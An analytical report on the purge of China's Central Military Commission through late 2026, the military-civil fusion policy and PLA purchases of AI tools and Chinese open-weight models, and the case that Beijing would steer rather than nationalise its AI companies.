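| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in post |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state CMC seat on 28 August; expelled from the party on 21 September |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023; expelled from the party in June 2024; sentenced to death in May 2026 |
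| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Same dates as Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Under investigation from November 2024; expelled from the party in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025; Politburo member since October 2026 |

### Counting the cases

Nobody outside the party knows how many officers the purge has removed. Officials usually announce a case late, and some officers stop appearing in public. In July 2026 Bloomberg put the losses since mid-2023 at two vice-chairmen and three ordinary members of the CMC, a former defence minister and at least a dozen senior generals who had overseen commands. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026), which carried the tally, described the purge as the biggest in half a century. The tally is conservative because it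 covers only the top ranks.

The best official evidence comes from the Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, held in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. The Politburo can expel a Central Committee member between plenums, but the next plenum has to confirm the decision, so the communiqué issued at the end of a plenum records these expulsions.

News reports of the October meeting gave the number of disciplinary cases as 33 or 34, depending on whether they counted only expulsions or everyone named. The full Chinese text, published as CCTV's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), names 34 people. The party's civilian discipline inspectors had reported on 18 of them and the CMC on the other 16. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33, while the other, former financial regulator Li Yunze, lost his party posts but kept his membership. According to Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), the 33 were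 24 full members of the Central Committee and 9 alternates, who attend without a vote and fill vacancies.

Attendance is another rough measure of the purges. The Central Committee began its term in 2022 with 376 full and alternate members, and Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) reported that only 279 attended the October plenum. Promoting alternates to full membership cannot explain the gap, since it leaves the total unchanged. But the 97 missing people include members removed at earlier plenums and may include some who had died or were ill, so the figure is not a count of purge victims.

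All 16 of the CMC's cases ended in expulsion. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) identified most of the officers' posts and noted that some of the cases had not been public before.

| Kind of post | Officers expelled in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| CMC leadership and departments (8) | Zhang Youxia; Liu Zhenli; Wang Renhua (legal affairs); Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang (both heads of the General Office, at different times); Zhao Xiaozhe (deputy head of the Science and Technology Commission); Zhang Lin (logistics); Wang Peng (training) |
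| Commanders and deputies (4) | Huang Ming (Northern Theatre); Wang Haijiang (Western Theatre); Li Qiaoming and Liu Faqing (ground force) |
| Commissars (4) | Liu Qingsong (Eastern Theatre); Li Wei (Strategic Support Force); Zhang Hongbing (People's Armed Police); Yang Cheng (Xinjiang) |

Outside the central departments, as many commissars fell as commanders and deputies. This fits Li's claim that political officers are no less corrupt than other officers. But the list is a poor sample, because it includes only officers senior enough to sit on the Central Committee and leaves out the colonels and major generals who make up most of the upper ranks.

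Zhong Shaojun's name may be the most surprising, since Xi had relied on this longtime aide to watch the army. AsiaOne had already reported in August that Zhong, by then a lieutenant general, had lost his seat in the legislature. Fang Yongxiang, who also later ran the General Office, was purged with him. If Xi cannot count on the people who prepare his papers, he has few other ways to find out what his generals are doing.

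### A commission of two

The Fifth Plenum also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Zhang, born in 1958, is a Rocket Force general who made his career in political work and discipline. The Party rarely adds anyone to the Politburo in the middle of its five-year term. 吳 (2026), in *實證「從嚴治黨」！中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選入政治局創32年來第2例*, found no other case since the promotion of Huang Ju, a Shanghai politician, in 1994.

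Zhang Shuguang has taken over the day-to-day running of military discipline from Zhang Shengmin. CCTV's *中央军委举行晋升上将军衔仪式 习近平颁发命令状并向晋衔的军官表示祝贺* (2026) shows Xi promoting Zhang Shuguang to general on 3 July together with Wang Gang, the new commander of the air force. Reports disagree about Zhang Shengmin's remaining role. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as deputy secretary of the army's discipline commission, while Caixin lists him as a deputy secretary of the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which supervises the whole party. Caixin is probably right, since the head of military discipline has customarily held the party post.

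Xi and Zhang Shengmin were the only members of the CMC when the plenum closed. By early December 2026 the party had announced no others. Neither has led troops in war, and no one on the commission now represents the joint staff, the services or the theatre commands.

Lower down, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found in August that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts. An acting commander can keep an organisation running but may hesitate to make decisions that a permanent successor could undo.

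The next regular chance to refill the commission is the party's 21st congress, which the plenum set for the second half of 2027. Xi could add members earlier at another plenum, just as he used one in 2025 to promote Zhang Shengmin to vice-chairman. Lin Ying-yu, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Radio Free Asia that he doubted the army would attempt a large operation before the congress while the commission had so few members.

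### How the accounts fare

Herspring's account of shared values fits recent events badly. A party whose officers had absorbed its values would have little reason to accuse its most senior general of disloyalty. The charge alone is weak evidence, because Chinese party investigators routinely treat corruption as a political offence and may call an officer disloyal when he only took bribes and lied about them. But the party made such accusations against one group of top officers after another, which suggests little trust on either side.

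Herspring's observation that political and line officers grow close better explains the purges. This closeness allowed the Soviet party to relax, but in China it may have allowed commanders and commissars to sell promotions together, which gave the party's leader more reason to worry.

The purge also fits poorly with Joffe and Mulvenon's account. They expected the army to guard promotions, among other things, but Xi has taken promotions over and jailed the people who used to manage them. No unit is known to have resisted, and the party announced no concession. The official defence budget did keep growing, by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, so officers may still have felt they got something in return. A weaker version of the account would still hold, in which the army had a bargain under Jiang and Hu and Xi ended it when he found he could.

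Perlmutter and LeoGrande's account fits the purges better than its age would suggest. The October list included generals, a regional party secretary, a former industry minister, a former head of the party's foreign liaison office, and four leaders of the state companies that build China's nuclear equipment, missiles, spacecraft and ships. Lin connects these four with Zhang Youxia, who once ran the army's armaments department. If Lin is right, soldiers and civilian managers had worked together in one network, and Xi dismantled it as a whole.

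But calling this network a dual elite stretches the term, because it differs from the elite of 1982. Those leaders had led both soldiers and civilians, and their shared past gave them some trust in each other. The people on the October list were specialists who did business together. Above them, only Xi had authority over both soldiers and civilians, and he shared no wartime past with them.

Li gets a good deal right about commissars and Xi's weak connections, and the fate of Zhong Shaojun supports him on both. His positive claim is harder to defend. An army under professional control would not usually lose its joint staff chief, training chief and several theatre commanders within a few years. Even if all of them were corrupt, its civilian leaders would value their experience. The party also treats loyalty as more than a formality. Radio Free Asia noted that a 30 October commentary in the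 army's newspaper called political loyalty fundamental and demanded that the army carry out the chairman responsibility system.

Li could answer that such commentaries are as nominal as the opening paragraph, and that the party will return to training once it has removed the corrupt. The choice of Zhang Shengmin weakens that answer, because Xi needed a second man on the commission and kept a specialist in discipline instead of adding a specialist in war.

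The evidence is also mixed for the view that party organisations control the army from inside. Committees and commissars seem to have done little to stop the trade in promotions, since their own leaders took part in it. Discipline inspectors eventually brought the offenders down, but Zhang Shengmin had been in charge of military discipline since 2017, the period when most of these officers were rising to the top. Either his inspectors missed the evidence, or they had it and Xi chose to wait. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the two explanations have very different implications for how the system works.

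### Strong control, failed control or personal rule

The party presents the purge as proof of its strength. The Fifth Plenum claimed that "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military" were gone, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The next day, Zhang Fuhai, a senior discipline official, told reporters that the party would "rather offend thousands than let down 1.4 billion people", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). According to the official statement on Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the army had become purer and better able to fight.

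There is a serious argument, which does not depend on the slogans, that the party has not lost control of its army. In many authoritarian states, arresting the most senior general would be dangerous because he knows the other commanders, and they have reason to fear that they will be next. Xi removed his most senior general and most of the commission without a visible protest from any unit.

This reading has trouble explaining why the party had to keep purging its own replacements. Wang Houbin took command of the Rocket Force after one scandal and was purged in another. Li Shangfu lasted seven months as defence minister. Xi had approved all the senior appointments, under rules meant to prevent the trading of posts that went on under Hu. His defenders can say that corruption had spread so far before 2012 that no clean candidates were left, but by 2022 Xi had led the army for ten years, which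 was enough time for a good system to find some.

A reading that stresses failure starts from this poor record. If the charges are true, the vice-chairmen and the head of political work were corrupt while they ran the system meant to prevent corruption. The damage may extend beyond appointments to equipment. Lin asks whether the defence companies whose leaders were removed also cut corners on the weapons they made. If they did, Xi spent years approving budgets for equipment that worked less well than he was told.

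But failed control is a poor explanation for the army's obedience. If officers had escaped the party's control, Zhang Youxia and his colleagues should have been able to protect themselves, or at least to make their removal politically damaging. This account also assumes that the official charges are true, though they came from investigators working for Xi and no independent court or newspaper examined the evidence. Some of the accused may have been no more corrupt than colleagues who kept their jobs.

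One interpretation based on this suspicion is that Xi has replaced the party's control of the army with his own. Analysts quoted by Hürriyet Daily News think the purge clears the way for him to extend his rule at the 2027 congress, and the Associated Press reports that most observers expect him to take a fourth term. The Associated Press's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) describes the motive slightly differently, as securing loyalty to both the party and Xi. On the personal-rule view, Zhang Youxia was dangerous because he was the only officer with enough standing of his own to refuse Xi, and his corruption, real or not, gave Xi the means to remove him.

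The personal rule account explains the two-man commission well. A leader might leave the other seats empty if he feared rivals more than he wanted sound military advice. The account also explains the choice of Zhang Shengmin, who has no troops of his own and owes his position to Xi.

The personal-rule account is less able to explain whom Xi removed. Zhong Shaojun, Miao Hua and He Weidong had all risen through his favour, and a ruler who builds a personal following doesn't usually destroy it. One can answer that dictators often fear their closest followers most, because those followers know enough to be dangerous. But then almost any purge would confirm the theory, since sparing these men would also have counted as evidence of personal rule.

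Xi has also kept the party's procedures. He took the cases of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli through the legislature, the Politburo and the Central Committee, even though the outcome was never in doubt. The October plenum also called for stricter rules on how the top leader of each organisation uses his power. Few people expect those rules to bind Xi, but he seems to need the party's procedures to make his decisions last, and a successor would inherit those procedures.

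Much of the disagreement comes from confusing Xi's power to remove officers with his ability to judge them. There is now very strong evidence that he can remove anyone in the PLA, but his record of choosing people is poor, and the organisations that should help him choose have done hardly better. Party control by committee has weakened at the top, because a two-member commission can't decide much collectively, while lower-level committees still meet as before.

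The evidence can't confirm or refute Li's prediction that officers would follow whoever won a struggle inside the leadership. No such struggle has become public since Xi took over, and the fact that officers didn't resist his purges shows only that they thought he would win. The claim that the PLA is now Xi's own army would need a harder test, such as an order from him that the rest of the leadership opposed.

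Losses among the CMC's staff may matter as much to a military AI programme as losses on the commission itself. The Science and Technology Commission lost a deputy head, and the General Office lost two former or serving directors, so Xi would have fewer people he could trust to report accurately on the programme.

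## What military-civil fusion is and how much civilian AI it has brought to the army

Party committees and commissars control the people inside the PLA. Most of China's AI researchers work outside it, in companies and universities, and military-civil fusion is the party's main policy for making their work available to the army. Its forerunner instead aimed to make the arms industry useful to civilians.

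### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced a policy called civil-military integration. It encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). An arms factory could start making motorcycles, for example. Deng wanted to help the civilian economy and make the defence industry more efficient.

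Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy. In Xi's version, civilians must also strengthen the army. His stated objective is an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (quoted in Kania's 2023 testimony to a US congressional commission). Officials pursue it mainly by encouraging technology to move from civilian firms and laboratories to the PLA, and by opening military procurement to new suppliers so that the old state arms makers face some competition.

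The policy was most visible in the mid-2010s. Chinese premiers included it in their annual report to the legislature from 2014, according to Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* The Five-Year Plan that began in 2016 mentioned it at least ten times, according to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024).

In January 2017 the Politburo created a central commission for military-civil fusion and put Xi in charge. IBTimes UK's *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission* quotes the Politburo's description of it as the central agency for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination". The commission has no troops of its own, but because Xi chairs it, it can settle disputes between the civilian ministries and the army.

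### Why the name faded

Fritz found in *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* that Chinese academic papers replaced the older term with "fusion" in the same pattern as the Five-Year Plans. Chinese leaders later left the term out of the premier's 2020 report and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025.

Liza Tobin, a China director on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, credits American pressure for the change. She told The Wire China that Washington had deliberately begun to talk about fusion much more, and that "we made it radioactive". The timing fits, since the American campaign began in the second half of President Trump's first term. But Tobin was describing the success of her own government's policy, and McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear.

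The leadership may also have moved on to a larger programme. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls National Strategic Integration the successor to fusion. IGCC (2025), from a University of California research institute, describes it as a broader effort to join the most strategic parts of the economy, science, the army and the security system. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that wanted a bigger programme had another reason to rename it if the old name was getting its companies into trouble abroad.

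The aims remain despite the change of name. According to IDSA, the commission that Xi has headed since 2017 is still responsible for overall design and coordination. The legislature approved a new Five-Year Plan in March 2026, and Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies a whole section of it as dealing with military-civil fusion. The section calls for better "green channels", or fast routes, to bring advanced civilian technology into military use. It also discusses, for the first time, how the army should submit its requirements, and calls for military and local government plans to be drawn up together.

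Officials also use the term "new quality combat forces" for the military side of the policy. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* describes this as the combination of emerging technology with military capability, and says many party documents and military commentaries discussed it in late 2025. One of the commentaries came from General Zhang Youxia, shortly before the investigation into him became public.

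### How a civilian firm becomes a military supplier

Fusion consists of several separate mechanisms, and a company may use only one of them. The easiest to observe from outside is the open tender. The PLA publishes a request, companies and institutes bid, and a notice later names the winner. Previously, only the state's defence conglomerates could compete to supply most major weapons, and the PLA usually negotiated with a single supplier. Open tenders let in firms with no history in the arms trade.

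According to McFaul and colleagues, a firm that does well on a small public contract may get access to contracts that the army awards privately, by invitation or without competition. Military work can also have higher profit margins than the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers receive subsidies and gain in reputation. These benefits help explain why thousands of organisations bid for fairly small jobs. Because some contracts are awarded privately, the later and larger stages of a successful relationship may not be publicly visible.

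Licences limit who can take part. A supplier usually has to register with the army and, for secret work, show that it can keep secrets. Universities face similar demands. *Role of Military Civil Fusion*, a 2025 article from Marine Corps University, quotes the researcher Zi Yang on universities that must reorganise to meet the party secrecy office's requirements and then undergo repeated inspections. A professor with foreign students and foreign funding may decide that the army's money isn't worth meeting these demands.

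Civilian AI also reaches the army through shared research, though more slowly. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, has signed cooperation agreements with two state companies that make missiles and spacecraft, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University has agreements with the state's aircraft and shipbuilding groups. Researchers in such partnerships can work on a military problem for years without selling the army a product.

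Public investment funds provide capital for military-civil fusion. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It later sold a medium-sized combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

Technical standards also affect how easily civilian firms can sell to the army, though they attract less attention. If the army accepts the data formats and connectors that civilian customers use, a software firm can sell it an existing product. Otherwise, the firm has to build a second version for a customer that may order only once.

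Most of these mechanisms make military business attractive, or at least possible. The state can also pressure companies through regulators and party channels, but a firm that bids for a tender has usually chosen to bid.

### Who won the army's AI contracts

The study by McFaul and colleagues is the best public measure of the results. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified these notices using keyword lists and an OpenAI model, and a person decided cases where the two disagreed.

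In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the owners and history of the repeat winners and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. This left 338 organisations with two or more awards, which the researchers sorted into three groups: state firms, which report state ownership; research institutions, which are mostly universities and institutes; and nontraditional vendors, which are companies that do not report state ownership.

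| | State firms | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with two or more awards | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total value, where disclosed | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value, where disclosed | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

The study does not give the two state-firm counts in its text, but they follow from its other figures.

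Nearly three quarters of the 338 repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, and they won more contracts than either of the other groups. But state firms won bigger contracts, taking about 63 per cent of the disclosed money that went to repeat winners, while nontraditional vendors took 26 per cent. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were traditional suppliers, either state firms or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

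The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, won 92 contracts through its many institutes. China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of radars and military electronics, won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that have long worked with the PLA, together won 114. The speech-technology company iFlytek Digital won 20, the most of any nontraditional vendor.

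Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That might pay a small team for a year or two, but it is far too little to train a leading AI model. The whole sum, spread over two years, is well under 1 per cent of China's military spending. The PLA may be spending much more on AI in secret, but the open tenders do not show it paying to develop AGI.

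Purchases grew. Part of the data for early 2023 is missing, so the study compares May to December of each year. The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the study gives the increase as 16 per cent. Their value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

The study also found that the three groups each won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state firms face real competition. This is weak evidence because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders, so the losses of a small company that regularly came fifth would not be recorded. The state firms may also have been bidding for different and more valuable work.

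### What the contract data can't show

Public award notices don't cover the PLA's secret purchases. These probably include its most sensitive projects, which may go mainly to the trusted state firms. If so, the open data overstates newcomers' importance. It could also understate their importance, since a newcomer that did well may have moved on to private contracts.

The label "nontraditional" depends on how a company describes itself, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of these vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Tengden counts as nontraditional, yet its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design two fighter jets, and regional governments were among its investors. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when it passed to new owners whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives.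 Both companies depart from the old system of state arms factories, but neither is an outsider from the consumer market.

The researchers also define AI broadly, counting contracts for drones, virtual-reality trainers, data storage and robots as well as language models and image recognition. A rise in the total may therefore reflect spending on drones more than on the software that could lead to AGI.

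The study also does not classify organisations that won only one contract. By subtraction, there are 1,222 of them, and they account for more than two fifths of the notices. Many are probably small private firms, which would strengthen the case that the supplier base has widened. They may also have tried military work once and given up.

The hardest question to answer is whether fusion caused any of this, and McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell. Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, when official enthusiasm for fusion was at its height. This timing suggests that the policy had an effect, but China's civilian technology industry was booming in the same years, and an army that wanted AI would have had to buy from younger companies under almost any policy. A test would need to compare these contracts with the army's purchases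 before the reforms, or with its purchases of a technology in which private firms have no advantage.

The universities provide better evidence that military work has spread beyond the institutions that traditionally did it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by the risk of working with them, based on their defence and security links. Of the 51 universities with two or more AI contracts, 29 were rated high or very high risk, 14 were rated medium or low, and 8 were missing from the tracker. East China Normal University, for example, was rated low but won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, so a foreign university that relied on the tracker would have had little warning of this work.

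### What the army asks for

Requests for proposals show more about what the buyer wanted than award notices, which name the sellers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. They read a large subset closely, focusing on command, intelligence and communications.

The PLA sought many separate tools for a wide range of tasks. It wanted systems to combine data from different sensors, track ships and submarines, watch objects in space, translate foreign languages, protect computer networks and guard its bases. It also wanted tools for propaganda, including faked video. Several requests were for software to gather news and social media from around the world and predict political events. The documents included no request for a major weapons system, and none of the aims that Probasco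 and colleagues describe amounts to building a general intelligence.

The PLA showed a recurring interest in software to help commanders make decisions. Many armed forces want this, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special reason, because its leaders doubt the judgement of their own officers. The purges since 2023 must have deepened that doubt. Such software could let the army's leaders see more and rely less on what subordinates choose to report, provided that the subordinates don't control its input data.

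Some requests concerned surveillance of individuals. One was for a tool to screen thousands of people's online activity for behavior such as gambling and using software to bypass internet controls. The researchers could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the army was buying civilian AI to do part of the work of its political officers and discipline inspectors.

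Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the army is experimenting, trying many cheap prototypes and expecting some to fail. This approach suits software firms better than the arms industry's long programmes do. Yet many of the requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies, sometimes the best in AI.

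Probasco and colleagues found no evidence of how well the requested products worked or how many of them the PLA adopted. Other researchers will have trouble checking the study, because the documents have disappeared from the internet and Probasco's team chose not to cite them individually. The study is reliable evidence of what the PLA wanted in 2023 and 2024, though the PLA may have kept its most important requests secret.

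### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA also asked for models made by DeepSeek, a company founded only in 2023. Probasco and colleagues mention this to show that the three-year rule did not apply to every request. But the rule may still have applied to these requests, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an older company could bid for the contract, download the model and install it. This explanation matters more for the relationship between the army and the AI companies, because DeepSeek would not have to bid or even know about the project.

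Newer evidence comes from a joint report on Chinese AI models that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the report, which cites purchasing records that name the products of five Chinese developers: DeepSeek, the internet company Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax. The table is based on the description of those records in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

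| Date of record | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model for a military office network, which local users could adapt |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and building AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
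| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training facility for cyber personnel |

These documents have dates and product names, which makes them stronger evidence than a general claim that Chinese companies must serve the army. They show that the PLA's interest has spread from one developer to most of the leading ones, and from office work to command. But they describe what the military wanted to buy, and according to IANS, the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

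The May 2026 project required the models to run on an internal military network with no connection to the internet. This is possible because the weights are public, so the army can copy them to its own computers, adapt the model with its own data and use it without sending anything to the developer. In terms of the six decisions, the PLA then holds a copy of the weights, orders its use and can switch that copy off. The developer still decides what to train next without the PLA's input, but it cannot control what the army does with the copy.

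*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees mainly investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. One of these companies, the rental platform Airbnb, told investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one. A Chinese military hospital could likewise use Qwen without any relationship with Alibaba.

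American developers are in a similar position, even though they do not publish the weights of their best models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defence. This does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic work for the PLA, and a Chinese company should not be assumed to work for it merely because the army likes its product.

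### The visits to Zhipu

The House report makes a more serious claim about Zhipu. In an annex separate from the purchasing records, the committees say that people associated with a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The unit's work is understood to include intercepting communications and cyber espionage. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu.

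In American intelligence reports, that expression normally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but there isn't enough of it to be sure. The committees do not say what the visitors discussed. They may have been negotiating a contract, asking for technical help, warning the company about its security or seeing a demonstration. The purpose matters because buying technical support would be ordinary business, unlike joint work on cyber operations.

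The unit may have been interested in Zhipu because of its model's ability at cyber tasks. In the foreword to the report, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee note that an American standards agency had judged the model the most capable at such tasks of any with public weights. Since the unit could have downloaded the model without visiting, its repeated visits suggest that it wanted something else, such as advice, adaptation or early access to the next version. That inference rests on a finding that is itself uncertain.

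The report's purpose is another reason for caution. Both chairmen are Republicans who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evidence of military links helps their case. They also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so they may know more about Zhipu than they have published. Readers outside the government can judge only the public part.

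### How close the labs are to the army

The Cairo Review essay on nationalisation disagrees, finding "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with American developers, whose models the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already use. It adds that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

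The contract data gives the essay some support. The private companies that McFaul and colleagues describe in detail make drones, simulators, satellite-data software and speech tools. None is among the five developers in the House records. Only 5 of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters the researchers could locate are in Zhejiang province, although Alibaba and DeepSeek are based there. But this evidence is dated, because the contract notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous, and the army's demand for commercial language models seems to have grown a great deal since.

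The essay was also online by July 2026, four months before the House report, so its author could not have considered the visits to Zhipu. The claim of "no evidence" is now too strong for Zhipu, unless one rejects the committees' finding. It is also too strong for iFlytek, if iFlytek counts as an AI lab, because the company helped build China's voice-surveillance system and its former subsidiary sells the PLA translation and decision software.

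The purchasing records are good evidence that the PLA wants to use the leading Chinese models, but poor evidence that the labs are helping it. The Cairo Review's claim is about the labs' involvement, so it is compatible with the records on DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. It conflicts with them on Zhipu, because a channel to a military cyber unit would be a form of involvement, although the essay's word "deeply" could allow for limited involvement.

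Knowing who won the 2026 contracts would help to settle the matter. The Cairo Review's account would hold if the winners were state electronics firms that installed a downloaded model, but not if they were the labs or their subsidiaries, paid to do custom training or to send engineers to military sites. A lab's application for the army's secrecy clearance would also suggest closer involvement, since publishing weights online doesn't require one. For Zhipu, it would help to know the purpose of the visits and whether any company staff worked at the unit in return.

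Fusion has so far brought the army many small civilian products and, more recently, free access to some of the best models in the country. That access depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. The House committees' foreword mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Strictly enforcing such a policy would require developers to keep those models' weights private, because a file that anyone can download can't be restricted by country. The PLA would then have to buy access from the developer or get the party to order the developer to hand over a copy.

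## The case that Beijing would steer private AI companies

In an essay on nationalisation in the Summer 2026 issue of The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo expects Beijing to leave China's AI companies in private hands and steer them. Beijing already has so many ways to influence the companies that it would gain little by owning them, and it could lose a good deal. A Chinese AI company would probably obey if the party ordered it to hand over a copy of its weights, and many people in Washington conclude from this that Beijing could nationalise its leading laboratories overnight. Triolo calls that assumption partly true and mostly misleading.

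### What a takeover would put at risk

China's best models come from companies that compete fiercely with each other. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, David Lin (2026) describes a market of some 5,100 AI firms in what Chinese commentators call *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that it wipes out everyone's profits. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies also poach each other's researchers with offers worth millions.

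Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks this pressure explains China's progress at least as well as any government plan. He gives the example of open-weight models, which Chinese companies began publishing because they needed users and were short of computing power, though no ministry told them to. According to a study he cites, Chinese open-weight models now make up 17.1 per cent of AI model downloads worldwide, against 15.9 per cent for American ones.

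A takeover could damage the laboratories because, as Triolo points out, they depend on elite engineers, contact with foreign research, paying customers and the freedom to try odd ideas. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best people, spend its time reporting to officials and fall behind even with priority access to the state's computers. He thinks Beijing knows this, because it repeatedly addresses researchers' pay, movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms in its policy documents. In 2025 the legislature passed a Private Economy Promotion Law that reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy.

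The best evidence for his view is what Beijing did the last time its companies fell behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders loosened the rules instead of gathering the country's researchers into a state laboratory. A study of Chinese AI policy since 2017 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that the leadership has repeatedly given companies more room when it felt technologically weak and tightened control when it felt strong. This pattern is suggestive at most, because it is based on three or four changes of direction over a few years. The evidence from 2022 is also limited because no one then had reason to treat a chatbot as a weapon.

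Lin's article also contains an argument against relying on the market. Price wars reward cheap products, and he thinks they leave long-term research underfunded. Xi has acknowledged gaps in China's original innovation. If AGI needs years of work with nothing to sell, most of these companies may never attempt it. DeepSeek is the obvious exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company was interested only in making models more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

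### The levers

Steering works through several separate powers, and most of them are better at preventing things than at getting things done.

**Registration.** A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Carnegie counts 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The regulator's teams test how models answer politically sensitive questions, and it can delay or block a release. A first draft of the rules would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls. The final version of July 2023 covers only output that the general public can see (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026), so a company may train a model and use it internally without asking the regulator. This is a large gap for AGI, because a very capable model could matter a great deal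 before anyone outside the company had used it.

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation, or cell, wherever three or more full party members work, and the Company Law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private one, the cell's job is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law. It has no vote on what the firm builds, and its secretary does not co-sign orders as a military commissar does. A cell can pass messages between the party and the firm, and it has more influence when its secretary is also a senior manager.

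State investors sometimes buy a special-rights share, a stake of about 1 per cent in a technology company's subsidiary that comes with the right to appoint a director. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought such a share in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The director can see plans early and object to them, but how much the director can block depends on the subsidiary's articles of association. That subsidiary also may not be the one that trains the company's models.

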